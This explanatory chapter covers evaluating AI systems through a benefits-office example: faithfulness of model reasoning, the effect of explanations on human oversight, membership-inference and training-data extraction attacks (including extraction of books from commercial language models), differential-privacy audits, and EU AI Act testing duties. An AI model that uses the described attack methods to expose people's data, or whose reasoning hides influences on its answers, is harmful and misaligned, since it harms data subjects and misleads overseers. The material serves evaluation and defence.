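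They also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, one model had an almost 90 per cent chance of acknowledging the hint at least once in 16 tries, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. More tries made little difference when the hint was in attached data or visual markers. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that acknowledged the hint in only 13 per cent of its responses would also reach 89 per cent over 16 independent tries (1 − 0.87¹⁶). An officer normally reads one response, so the rate for a single try matters more in practice.

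The objection is a good reason not to treat every omission as deception, but omissions still do harm because a reader who relies on the text will miss the influence. Written reasoning can alert a tester to a problem, but if it doesn't mention an influence, that is not good evidence that there was none. The benefits office can test for particular influences by adding an irrelevant comment to some files and comparing the answers.

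### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation can pass technical tests and still not help its readers. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

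Professionals may not do much better. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients described in short case histories. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw explanations of those predictions, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the original level, and chance could explain the small improvement. DeGrave and colleagues had used similar explanations to find a fault, but unlike clinicians with a patient to diagnose, they were looking for one and had time to run further tests.

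The benefits office can measure how explanations affect its own officers. Suppose it randomly divides the model's 300 flags into two equal groups, each with 60 right and 90 wrong flags. Officers glance at each application and decide whether to keep the flag and carry out a full check. They see explanations for only one group.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags kept (of 60) | 45 | 52 |
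| Wrong flags dismissed (of 90) | 45 | 30 |
| Correct decisions (of 150) | 90 | 82 |
| Full checks carried out | 90 | 112 |

The explanations make officers more willing to trust the model, whether it is right or wrong. With them, officers find seven more errors but carry out 22 more checks. At the earlier figures of 100 euros saved per error and 40 euros per check, the office saves an extra 700 euros but spends an extra 880, so the explanations cost it a net 180 euros.

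## Privacy: what does a model reveal about the people in its data?

Publishing more about a model helps outsiders to check it, but the model may also reveal things about the people whose records trained it. Information about them can escape at three points, and each needs its own tests:

- The dataset: someone who obtains the benefits office's past applications may recognise a person in them, even without names.
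- The trained model: its parameters may have absorbed details of particular applications, so anyone with a copy might recover them after the office has deleted the originals.
- The outputs: someone who can only submit applications and see the model's probabilities may still learn something about past applicants.

Privacy overlaps with security and confidentiality. Security protects a system against break-ins, theft and tampering, such as adversarial inputs that change its outputs. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see certain information, which need not be about a person and can include the office's source code. A model can be secure and still have poor privacy, because an authorised user may learn about a past applicant through ordinary queries. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, takes a similar view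 of datasets. In its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), it accepts that access limits and encryption help to protect people, but not that they make data anonymous by themselves.

### Membership inference

In a membership inference test, the tester tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns the diagnosis. The test also helps assess whether an attacker could recover whole records, because an attacker who can't tell whether a record was in the data can't have recovered it from the model.

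The simplest attack uses the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is about a case. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that records with a low loss were among them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on a model trained on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. When half of the photographs tested came from the training data and half did not, the attack was right about 59 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for random guessing.

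The attack could not confidently identify any photograph as a member of the training data. Only 48 per cent of the photographs in the lowest 1 per cent by loss were members, because the model has a low loss on easy photographs whether or not it was trained on them. The attack was reliable only for identifying non-members, which made up all of the 1 per cent with the highest loss.

Average accuracy can also make a dangerous attack look harmless. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1 per cent of people and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05 per cent of the time about anybody. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05 per cent (for the first, 0.1% × 100 + 99.9% × 50), but only the first is of practical use, because the people it is always right about are known.

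They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) at a very low false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members).

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model | Average accuracy | Members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An older attack aimed at unusual photographs | 53.5% | 2.2% |
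| Likelihood ratio attack | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The likelihood ratio attack is their own. It allows for the fact that some records are easier than others:

1. Train many similar models, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. Measure how confident each model is in the record's correct label. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not.
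3. Query the real model, and divide the height of the first curve at its confidence by the height of the second.

Suppose that, on a suitable scale, confidence in one benefits application averages 4 when the application is in the training data and 1 when it is not, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the real model's confidence is 3, the ratio is e^(−0.5) ÷ e^(−2), or about 4.5, which is evidence that the application was in the training data. To keep false positives very rare, the tester would require a much higher ratio before concluding that anyone's application was included.

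*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false positive rates for an attacker who sees only a model's outputs. The attack takes some effort, because the attacker needs data similar to the original training data and has to train extra models. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them for CIFAR-10, at about six minutes each.

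A model that performs well on new cases can still be vulnerable to the attack. At very low false positive rates, the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than the ImageNet models, even though the CIFAR-10 models classified about 90 per cent of new photographs correctly and the ImageNet models about 65 per cent.

### Attribute inference

An attacker who knows part of someone's record may use the model to infer the rest. Suppose an acquaintance knows everything on a person's benefits application except whether they have a disability, and also knows that officers found an error in it. The acquaintance could run the application through the model with and without a disability, and assume that the version with the higher predicted probability of an error is the true one.

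A high success rate does not prove that the model has leaked anything, because the attack may exploit a pattern that holds for people in general. The EDPB's guidelines suggest comparing what someone can infer about a person when that person's record is in the original data and when it is not. If the attack guesses disability correctly for 70 per cent of applicants whose records are in the training data, and for 68 per cent of them when the office trains the model without those records, nearly all of its success comes from general patterns. The EDPB would not count such patterns against the data's anonymity. They can still harm an applicant, but deleting that applicant's record would not prevent the harm.

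The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation count a method as successful if it identifies one person in a large dataset. But if a method infers the salaries of all employees and gets only one right, it succeeds only if the attacker knows which one. For the same reason, a low false positive rate matters in membership inference, since correct guesses are of little use to an attacker who cannot tell them from wrong ones. The consultation on the draft ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

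### Memorised text in language models

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. This matters for privacy because web text includes names, addresses and whole résumés. In an extraction test, the tester typically gives a model the beginning of a training text and checks whether the model continues with the original wording.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models may memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of the sequences in their training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Researchers have reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from models with public parameters.

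Commercial models have safeguards against revealing their training data, but these do not always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers extracted text from four commercial models in tests with fourteen books. They did not need a jailbreak for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. They extracted the most text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they adjusted the method to each model, so the results cannot be used to rank the models. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The results are also weak evidence about private documents, because a well-known book may occur many times in the training data and a personal letter only once.

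How much training text a test finds depends on how testers query the model. Many tests always take the model's most probable next word, but in normal use the word is chosen partly at random, so repeated tries make a given passage more likely to appear, as they do with jailbreaks. A passage with a 1 per cent chance of appearing on one try has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries, although a test that always takes the most probable word might never produce it.

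Testers can also overestimate memorisation. In an example from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), ChatGPT was told to repeat a quotation from *Star Trek* that was probably in its training data, and it did so exactly. It then did the same with newly written prose, so the accurate quotation was not evidence of memorisation. Testers can avoid this mistake by also running every test on comparable text that was not in the training data.

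Suppose the benefits office trains a language model on its old letters. When given the first half of each letter, the model correctly completes 80 of 1,000 letters from its training data and 75 of 1,000 similar letters that it never trained on. Official letters contain many standard sentences, so only the difference of 0.5 percentage points suggests memorisation, and chance could easily explain it. The office can get a clearer answer by planting "canaries", invented records such as a random nine-digit reference number, in the training data. A model that had never seen the number would have about a one in a billion chance of guessing it.

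### Differential privacy

These attacks measure leakage after training. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on leakage that developers can build into the training procedure. It compares two datasets that are the same except that one contains an additional record. A randomised procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results:

probability of the results with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

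The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. Here ε measures privacy loss and is unrelated to the attack budget ε in robustness tests. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At 0, adding the record makes no difference, and at 1 it can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually limit how much each record can influence training and then add random noise, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

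The definition also limits membership inference. Take as the set of results all the models for which an attacker would say "this record was in the data". If the record was included, the probability of such a model is the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and if it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Therefore:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε at 1 and δ near zero, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent can identify at most 0.27 per cent of members. With ε at 8, the formula gives a limit of 298 per cent, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing at that false positive rate. Buyers therefore learn very little when a developer advertises differential privacy without stating ε.

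An auditor can use the formula in reverse to check a claimed ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

Suppose a supplier tells the benefits office that its training method has an ε of 1. A tester trains 10,000 models on data that include a particular application and 10,000 on the same data without it. The attack classifies the application as included for 200 models in the first group (2 per cent) and 10 in the second (0.1 per cent). With δ near zero, ε must be at least ln(2 ÷ 0.1) = ln 20, or about 3.0, which contradicts the supplier's claim.

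The sample must be large enough to rule out luck, so auditors use a cautious low estimate of the true positive rate and a cautious high estimate of the false positive rate. With 95 per cent confidence limits on each rate:

| Models per group | Said "included": with, without | Cautious TPR | Cautious FPR | Lowest plausible ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200, 10 | 1.73% | 0.18% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 20, 1 | 1.2% | 0.56% | 0.8 |

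The observed rates are the same in both rows, but only the larger sample refutes an ε of 1.

### A published guarantee that failed its test

In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used attacks to investigate whether a standard private training method protects people better in practice than its proof guarantees. Such attacks can also expose a false guarantee. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited backpropagation clipping, a newly published method whose developers had released their code. The method trained a model to recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Its developers claimed an ε of 0.21 with a δ of 0.00001, which would have beaten the state of the art by a factor of 30.

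The audit had three steps:

1. The auditors took an image that was not in the training data, gave it a wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner, so that its effect on training would be easier to detect. They had tried 25 images and chosen the one that worked best.
2. They trained 100,000 models on the 60,000 ordinary images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the altered one.
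3. They guessed that a model had seen the altered image if its loss on that image was below 2.64. They had chosen this threshold using other models, which they then discarded so that the choice could not inflate the result.

The attack correctly identified 4,922 of the models trained with the altered image, a true positive rate of 4.922 per cent. It wrongly flagged 174 of the models trained without it, a false positive rate of 0.174 per cent. If ε had been 0.21, as claimed, an attack with that false positive rate could have made only about 216 correct identifications. Using cautious estimates of both rates, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value. The probability of reaching this conclusion by chance was below one in ten billion. A much smaller audit of 1,000 models, taking about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough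 to reject the claim with 99 per cent confidence.

The cause was that the code performed two operations in the wrong order. The same mistake is easier to see with incomes. Suppose an office publishes the average income of 100 people and first caps each income at 5,000 euros. One person can then change the average by at most 50 euros, so the office needs only enough noise to hide a change of that size. Now suppose the program divides each income by 100 before applying the cap. Someone with an income of 500,000 euros then adds 5,000 euros to the average, which the cap does not reduce, so noise designed to hide a change of 50 euros is 100 times too small.

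Backpropagation clipping processed images in batches of 4,096 and averaged their effects on the model. The code capped each image's effect after dividing by the batch size, but calculated the noise as if it had capped the effect before dividing. As a result, the noise was 4,096 times too small.

The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other code. They suggest a simple check, which the faulty code fails, that the combined effect of a batch never exceeds the batch size times the maximum declared for one image.

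Such faults remain common. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 12 open-source libraries that found 13 privacy violations.

| Software | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | The code limited extreme values but then used the original data | One extreme record could affect the result far more than the noise allowed for |
| Synthcity | One combination of settings reduced the noise to zero | The program released an exact value |
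| MOSTLY AI | Two steps each used the full ε, but the program counted only one | The true ε could be twice the reported one |
| Diffprivlib | The program took the list of possible labels from the private data | The result could reveal whether anyone had a rare label |

Cebere and colleagues found these faults without training thousands of models. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one record, substituting the recorded outputs at the same steps. If the two runs still differ in a part of the program that is supposed to be independent of the data, the program has a leak. The tool also measures how much the inputs to each noise step differ between the runs, and compares this with the maximum declared in the code. They call this method "grey-box", by which they mean that it uses access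 to the source code. They stopped auditing each implementation at the first fault, so the libraries may contain more.

### Why a failed attack does not prove privacy

If Tramèr and colleagues had found nothing, the claimed ε of 0.21 could still have been false. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about any record, but their audit used only one simple attack and one altered image. Another image might have been more exposed. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that a proof gives an upper bound on ε and an audit gives a lower one. If a supplier has proved an ε of 3 and an audit finds at least 0.5, the true value may be anywhere between them, provided the proof is correct and the code follows it.

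As in robustness tests, a stronger attack can overturn an earlier result. A tester who tried only the loss attack on the CIFAR-10 model might have declared it private. Extraction tests have the same limitation, because a model may have memorised a passage that no prompt has yet extracted.

Large models are particularly hard to audit because training them thousands of times is too expensive. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, describes a method that needs only one run. The auditor randomly includes or leaves out many test records at once, then guesses which ones the model trained on. This is less precise than auditing with many runs. For some training methods, the lower bound on ε from a single run seems to stay below the true value however many records the auditor uses, so a low result is especially weak evidence of privacy.

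### When a developer says that a model is anonymous

Developers have a strong legal reason to call a model anonymous, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous information. In response to questions from the Irish data protection authority, the European Data Protection Board concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, cannot be anonymous. Authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

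For other models, the likelihood that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident, must both be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". But because the condition applies to every person, a membership attack with an average accuracy close to 50 per cent would not be enough to show that a model meets it.

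The opinion says that authorities should consider how often, how widely and how well the developer has tested the model. It lists membership and attribute inference, the reproduction of training data, and attempts to reconstruct records among the attacks to test. It also states that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Ideally, the developer's documentation should include:

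- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not carrying one out, and any advice from the data protection officer;
- the measures taken to make identification less likely, the threats they address, and the sources of the training data;
- evidence of the model's theoretical resistance, such as the amount of training data relative to the number of parameters;
- reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results;
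- what the developer has told organisations that use the model about the remaining risks.

Having all these documents does not prove that the protective measures worked. But if an authority cannot confirm from them that the measures did work, it may conclude that the developer has not met its legal duty to demonstrate compliance.

The amount of testing required can depend on who has access to the model. If the benefits office lets only its own officers query its model, the authority may accept less extensive tests than if the office publishes the parameters. Anyone could then try any attack on the model for as long as they like.

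## Which categories of trustworthy AI the tests cover

Regulators and customers ask whether a system is fair, secure or transparent, and rarely ask for a particular test. Several official lists set out the properties that "trustworthy" AI should have. An organisation that wants to use its test results as evidence has to match each result to a category and identify the categories its tests don't cover.

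### The official lists

Four lists are especially influential:

- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework names seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has five principles. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, summarise them as sustainability; human rights, privacy and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.
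- An expert group that advised the European Commission published seven requirements in 2019. They concern human oversight and autonomy, technical robustness and safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, effects on society and the environment, and accountability.
- The EU's AI Act has requirements for high-risk systems. They cover risk management, including testing (Article 9), data (Article 10), transparency towards the organisations that use the system (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

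Only the AI Act is legally binding. The lists have much in common. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) found that the EU group's seven requirements had influenced other general frameworks or overlapped heavily with them. But a test can belong under different headings in different lists.

### Where the names mislead

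The lists all cover efficacy under other names. NIST treats results such as precision and recall as evidence that a system is "valid and reliable", which it considers the basis for the other characteristics. The EU expert group includes accuracy in technical robustness and safety. The AI Act uses "accuracy" for the whole property, but the word is also the name of a single metric. That metric is misleading at the benefits office, where errors are rare.

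Each list divides robustness differently. NIST covers steady performance under changed conditions under "valid and reliable", attacks under "secure and resilient", and danger to life, health or property under "safe". The AI Act separates robustness from cybersecurity, while the expert group combines robustness, security and safety. If the benefits office tests its model with misread digits and with deliberately reworded answers, both results belong under one heading in the expert group's list but under two in the Act.

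The Act's requirements for high-risk systems have no separate heading for privacy, because EU data protection law applies alongside them. A membership inference test would fit best under cybersecurity, since Article 15 mentions attacks on confidentiality. The requirements address bias mainly in the article on data, so a developer might check only the training data. However, a model can treat groups differently even if each group is well represented in its data.

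### What the tests cover

The table combines the lists' categories and shows which tests bear on each.

| Category | Tests that bear on it | What no test covers |
|---|---|---|
| Validity, reliability, accuracy | Test-set metrics, calibration, external validation, field trials | Whether the organisation should use AI for this purpose at all |
| Robustness and safety | Results by segment and period, random corruption, repeated questions, drift monitoring | How much harm is acceptable, and conditions that nobody has thought of |
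| Security | Adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection | Attacks that nobody has invented yet |
| Fairness | Selection rates, error rates and precision by group, counterfactual pairs | Which differences the task justifies |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure scores, and tests of whether explanations are faithful, stable and useful | Whether the reasons given are good enough to justify a decision |
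| Privacy | Membership and attribute inference, extraction, audits of differential privacy | Whether the organisation had the right to collect the data |
| Data quality and governance | Missing values, duplicates, wrong labels, coverage | Who should control the data and for how long |
| Human oversight | Trials of whether people notice and correct the system's mistakes | Which decisions people should keep for themselves |
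| Accountability | Checks that logs are complete enough to reconstruct a decision | Who should answer for harm, and what a victim is owed |
| Social and environmental well-being | Measurements of energy use, tests for harmful content | Whether the benefits to society outweigh the costs |

Human oversight and accountability have few direct tests because they depend mostly on people and institutions. The benefits office's trial of explanations measured human oversight as much as transparency, because it counted how many wrong flags the officers dismissed. But such a trial may not show how officers behave on a busy day or whether they fear criticism for overruling the model.

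For accountability, a tester could pick 50 old flags and try to establish which version of the model produced each one, from what data, and which officer acted on it. If the records are complete for only 35, the office can measure the problem and fix it. But even with complete records, an applicant whose payment was wrongly delayed may find that nobody has the authority to correct the error.

Researchers have also developed far more metrics for some categories than for others. In a survey whose main findings draw on 63 publications, McCormack and Bendechache found many metrics for fairness and few for transparency. Within fairness, there are many ways to compare groups' results, but they found no established metric for accessible design, and only questionnaires on whether the people affected had a say in the design. An organisation that starts from the available metrics may therefore compare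 groups' flag rates precisely without finding out whether blind applicants can complete the form.

### What the AI Act requires developers to test

The European Commission's web page *AI Act* classes some uses that affect access to essential services as high-risk, so the benefits office's model would probably count as high-risk. The page also gives a public benefit application as an example of a decision whose fairness may be hard to assess. According to the legal text reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, compliance depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the Act sets no fixed score that every system must reach.

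Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into use. The provider must choose suitable metrics and thresholds in advance. Suppose the benefits office requires recall of at least 55 per cent and a false positive rate of at most 12 per cent. Its model passes, with recall of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent. The model would have failed if the office had also applied the 12 per cent limit to each group, because it wrongly flags 17.1 per cent of the error-free applicants in group B. Setting thresholds in advance prevents the office from choosing whichever metric looks best after testing, but the office can still choose a metric that is easy to satisfy.

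Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Checks on labels and coverage help show whether data meets these requirements. The phrase "as far as possible" is sensible because researchers have found many wrong labels even in well-known test sets. If developers build a high-risk system without training a model on data, these rules apply only to the test data.

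Article 13 mainly requires disclosure. The instructions for a system must state its accuracy (including the metrics used), robustness, cybersecurity and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. A buyer can check that these figures are present by reading the instructions, but has to repeat the tests to find out whether they are right.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists several attacks that developers must guard against where relevant, including adversarial examples and data poisoning (tampering with the training data). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, lets some products meet the cybersecurity requirement by satisfying conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products.

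Testers often lack the data on ethnicity, health and other sensitive characteristics that they need to test for bias. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, and the same amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They also may not give other parties access to it, which could make it harder to hire an outside auditor. The extension does not require these organisations to test for bias.

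### AI Verify: three principles with technical tests

Singapore's AI Verify explicitly separates tests from process checks. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched it as a pilot in 2022 and released the software as open source in 2023. Its framework has 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being.

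All 11 principles have process checks, in which an organisation states whether it has taken certain steps and describes its evidence. Only fairness, explainability and robustness also have technical tests in the original toolkit. Some of the other eight can also be tested technically. Security, for example, has many tests, but an organisation using only this toolkit would cover it with answers and documents.

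The benefits office could produce a report as follows:

1. It installs the software on its own computers, so the model and the applications need not leave the office.
2. It loads the model, the test applications and the correct labels, and indicates which characteristics to compare.
3. It runs the technical tests. For fairness, a series of questions helps to choose a metric. For explainability, the software uses SHAP to estimate how much each field contributes to the outputs. For robustness, it alters the inputs and measures how performance changes.
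4. Staff answer the process questions and describe the supporting documents.
5. The software combines the test results and the answers in a report.

AI Verify sets no pass mark, and IMDA does not present a report as a guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. The organisation can run the tests itself, so a customer may want an outsider to repeat them. The explainability test uses SHAP, which produces explanations but does not measure how good they are. The office could therefore complete this part of the report without checking whether the explanations are faithful or help its officers.

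The original toolkit tested models that classify cases or predict a number, and could not test large language models. A list showing how much each of 20 form fields contributed to a prediction has no obvious equivalent for a chatbot that writes free text. In 2024, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA had set up to develop the software, released Project Moonshot. This toolkit combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful or mistaken output.

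A 2025 pilot, which paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations using generative AI, moved further towards testing whole applications. Its report advised testers to focus on the particular application's risks, not to expect ready-made test data to be suitable, to examine intermediate steps as well as final answers, and to be cautious about using language models as judges. For example, testers of a chatbot that answers questions about benefits might first check whether it retrieved the correct rule, and then whether it explained the rule well. The results would be more useful to the office than a general benchmark score, but harder to compare with another organisation's.

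### COMPL-AI: turning the AI Act into benchmarks

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) derives technical requirements for language models from the Act and matches them with existing benchmarks. The researchers, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, then tested 12 models.

Some legal terms were fairly easy to turn into tests. For robustness, the researchers could check whether a model's answers stayed correct when a question was reworded. For cybersecurity, they could check whether a user's message could override the model's original instructions. For transparency, they could ask a model whether it was human, and compare its stated confidence with how often it was right.

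The researchers found no suitable way to measure other requirements, such as explainability and corrigibility (how readily people can correct or stop a system). They also could not assess the quality of training data that developers kept secret. Their copyright and privacy tests checked whether a model had memorised particular texts and personal details, so a good score is weak evidence about the rest of the training data. Human oversight depends on the people who use a model, so a benchmark of the model alone cannot measure it.

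The results were scores from 0 to 1. Reuters reported in October 2024 that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged at least 0.75. But one of Mistral's models scored 0.38 on resistance to overridden instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 on discriminatory output. An average can hide such a weakness. A model with 0.90 in four areas and 0.38 in a fifth would average about 0.80.

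The models are now long out of date, and later reviewers found many faults in MMLU, one of the suite's benchmarks. A more lasting problem is that COMPL-AI tests a general model, while the Act's high-risk duties apply to a system with a particular purpose. A benefits office could learn from it that a model resists manipulation, but not whether the model applies the office's rules correctly. The scores also have no legal thresholds. The European Commission welcomed the project as a first step, but a good score does not prove compliance.

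### Standards and dates in December 2026

Technical standards are supposed to fill in much of the detail that the Act leaves open. If a system meets a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has referenced in its Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have the burden of disproving this.

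The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025). To save time, they decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the consultation would go into the standard's next version. The first version could therefore still have some known shortcomings.

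The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, the Parliament's timeline listed the other supporting standards as still in development.

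The one finished standard therefore concerns how an organisation manages its work, while the standards closest to technical testing are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists drafts on bias, dataset quality, cybersecurity and the evaluation of computer vision. A separate draft on accuracy appears in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more openness in how these standards are made.

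International standards are further along. Portail Qualité lists published ISO/IEC standards on data quality, the robustness of neural networks and the treatment of unwanted bias, as well as a series on testing AI that is still in development. Developers can use the published standards now, but following one does not by itself bring the legal presumption.

The European Union gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. As of December 2026, the testing duties in Articles 9 to 15 do not yet apply. The new dates are:

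- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, in areas such as recruitment, credit and public benefits.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Systems already in use before the relevant date generally don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The benefits office could therefore have several years before it must comply, but it can test its model now.

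### One metric does not settle a category

A table that matches tests with categories can suggest that a category is satisfied once somebody has computed a metric under it. Suppose the benefits office publishes these four results, all of them true:

| Category | Published result | What a closer test finds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 87% accuracy | Never flagging anyone would score 90% |
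| Robust | 86% accuracy with 1% of digits misread | The model finds only 30% of errors on paper forms |
| Fair | Ratio of 0.86 between groups' rates of not being flagged | Error-free applicants in group B are more than twice as likely to be flagged |
| Explainable | A simple rule matches 85% of outputs | The rule is "never flag" |

Official wording does not always prevent this. Under one item in NIST's framework, organisations should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The office could do both and still leave the gap between its groups unchanged. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turns this item into a statement for organisations to rate, which is that they regularly check whether their AI systems cause bias or unfairness and record what they find. The paper uses statements about actions because people can verify these more easily than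 a claim that a system is fair. This is reasonable for judging an organisation's habits, but agreement with the statement is weak evidence of how the system treats people.

The objection is strong against using the categories as a checklist, but weaker against using them to find gaps. The office can see that it hasn't tested for privacy if it has no result in that category, but it still needs to ask which claim each result supports. Readers can judge a specific result, such as "The model wrongly flags 7.8 per cent of error-free applicants in group A and 17.1 per cent in group B", but not a label like "fairness: tested".

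## From test results to a judgement of risk

The benefits office cannot decide whether to use its model from a test result alone, even one as specific as a recall of 60 per cent. It also needs to know how many people the model will affect (exposure), how badly a mistake harms them (severity), and how much harm the office is prepared to accept.

What counts as a risk depends partly on the definition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. The safety standard defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, while the general management standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A wrong flag that delays somebody's payment is a risk under the safety definition even if it doesn't affect the office's objectives.

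### From error rates to a year of mistakes

If the office receives 20,000 applications a year and they resemble the test set, every count becomes ten times as high.

| | Test set | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors found | 120 | 1,200 |
| Needless checks | 180 | 1,800 |
| Missed errors | 80 | 800 |

At the earlier figures of 40 euros per check and 100 euros saved per error found, the needless checks cost 72,000 euros and the missed errors 80,000 euros in lost savings. These amounts are similar for the office, but they leave out the effects on applicants. If each flag delays a payment by 20 days, applicants who made no mistake wait a combined 36,000 extra days. A delay may be a nuisance for someone with savings but lead to eviction for someone behind with the rent. Some missed errors cost the public money, while others leave an applicant with too little. Testing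 the model cannot establish how much weight each of these effects deserves.

Testers can at least calculate the trade-off. In the efficacy example, a lower flagging threshold produced 500 flags and found 150 errors in the test set. Over a year, it would find 300 more errors than the higher threshold but add 1,700 needless checks, nearly six for each extra error. Together, the extra checks would cost 80,000 euros and save 30,000. Managers might still choose the lower threshold if they thought leaving people underpaid was very serious.

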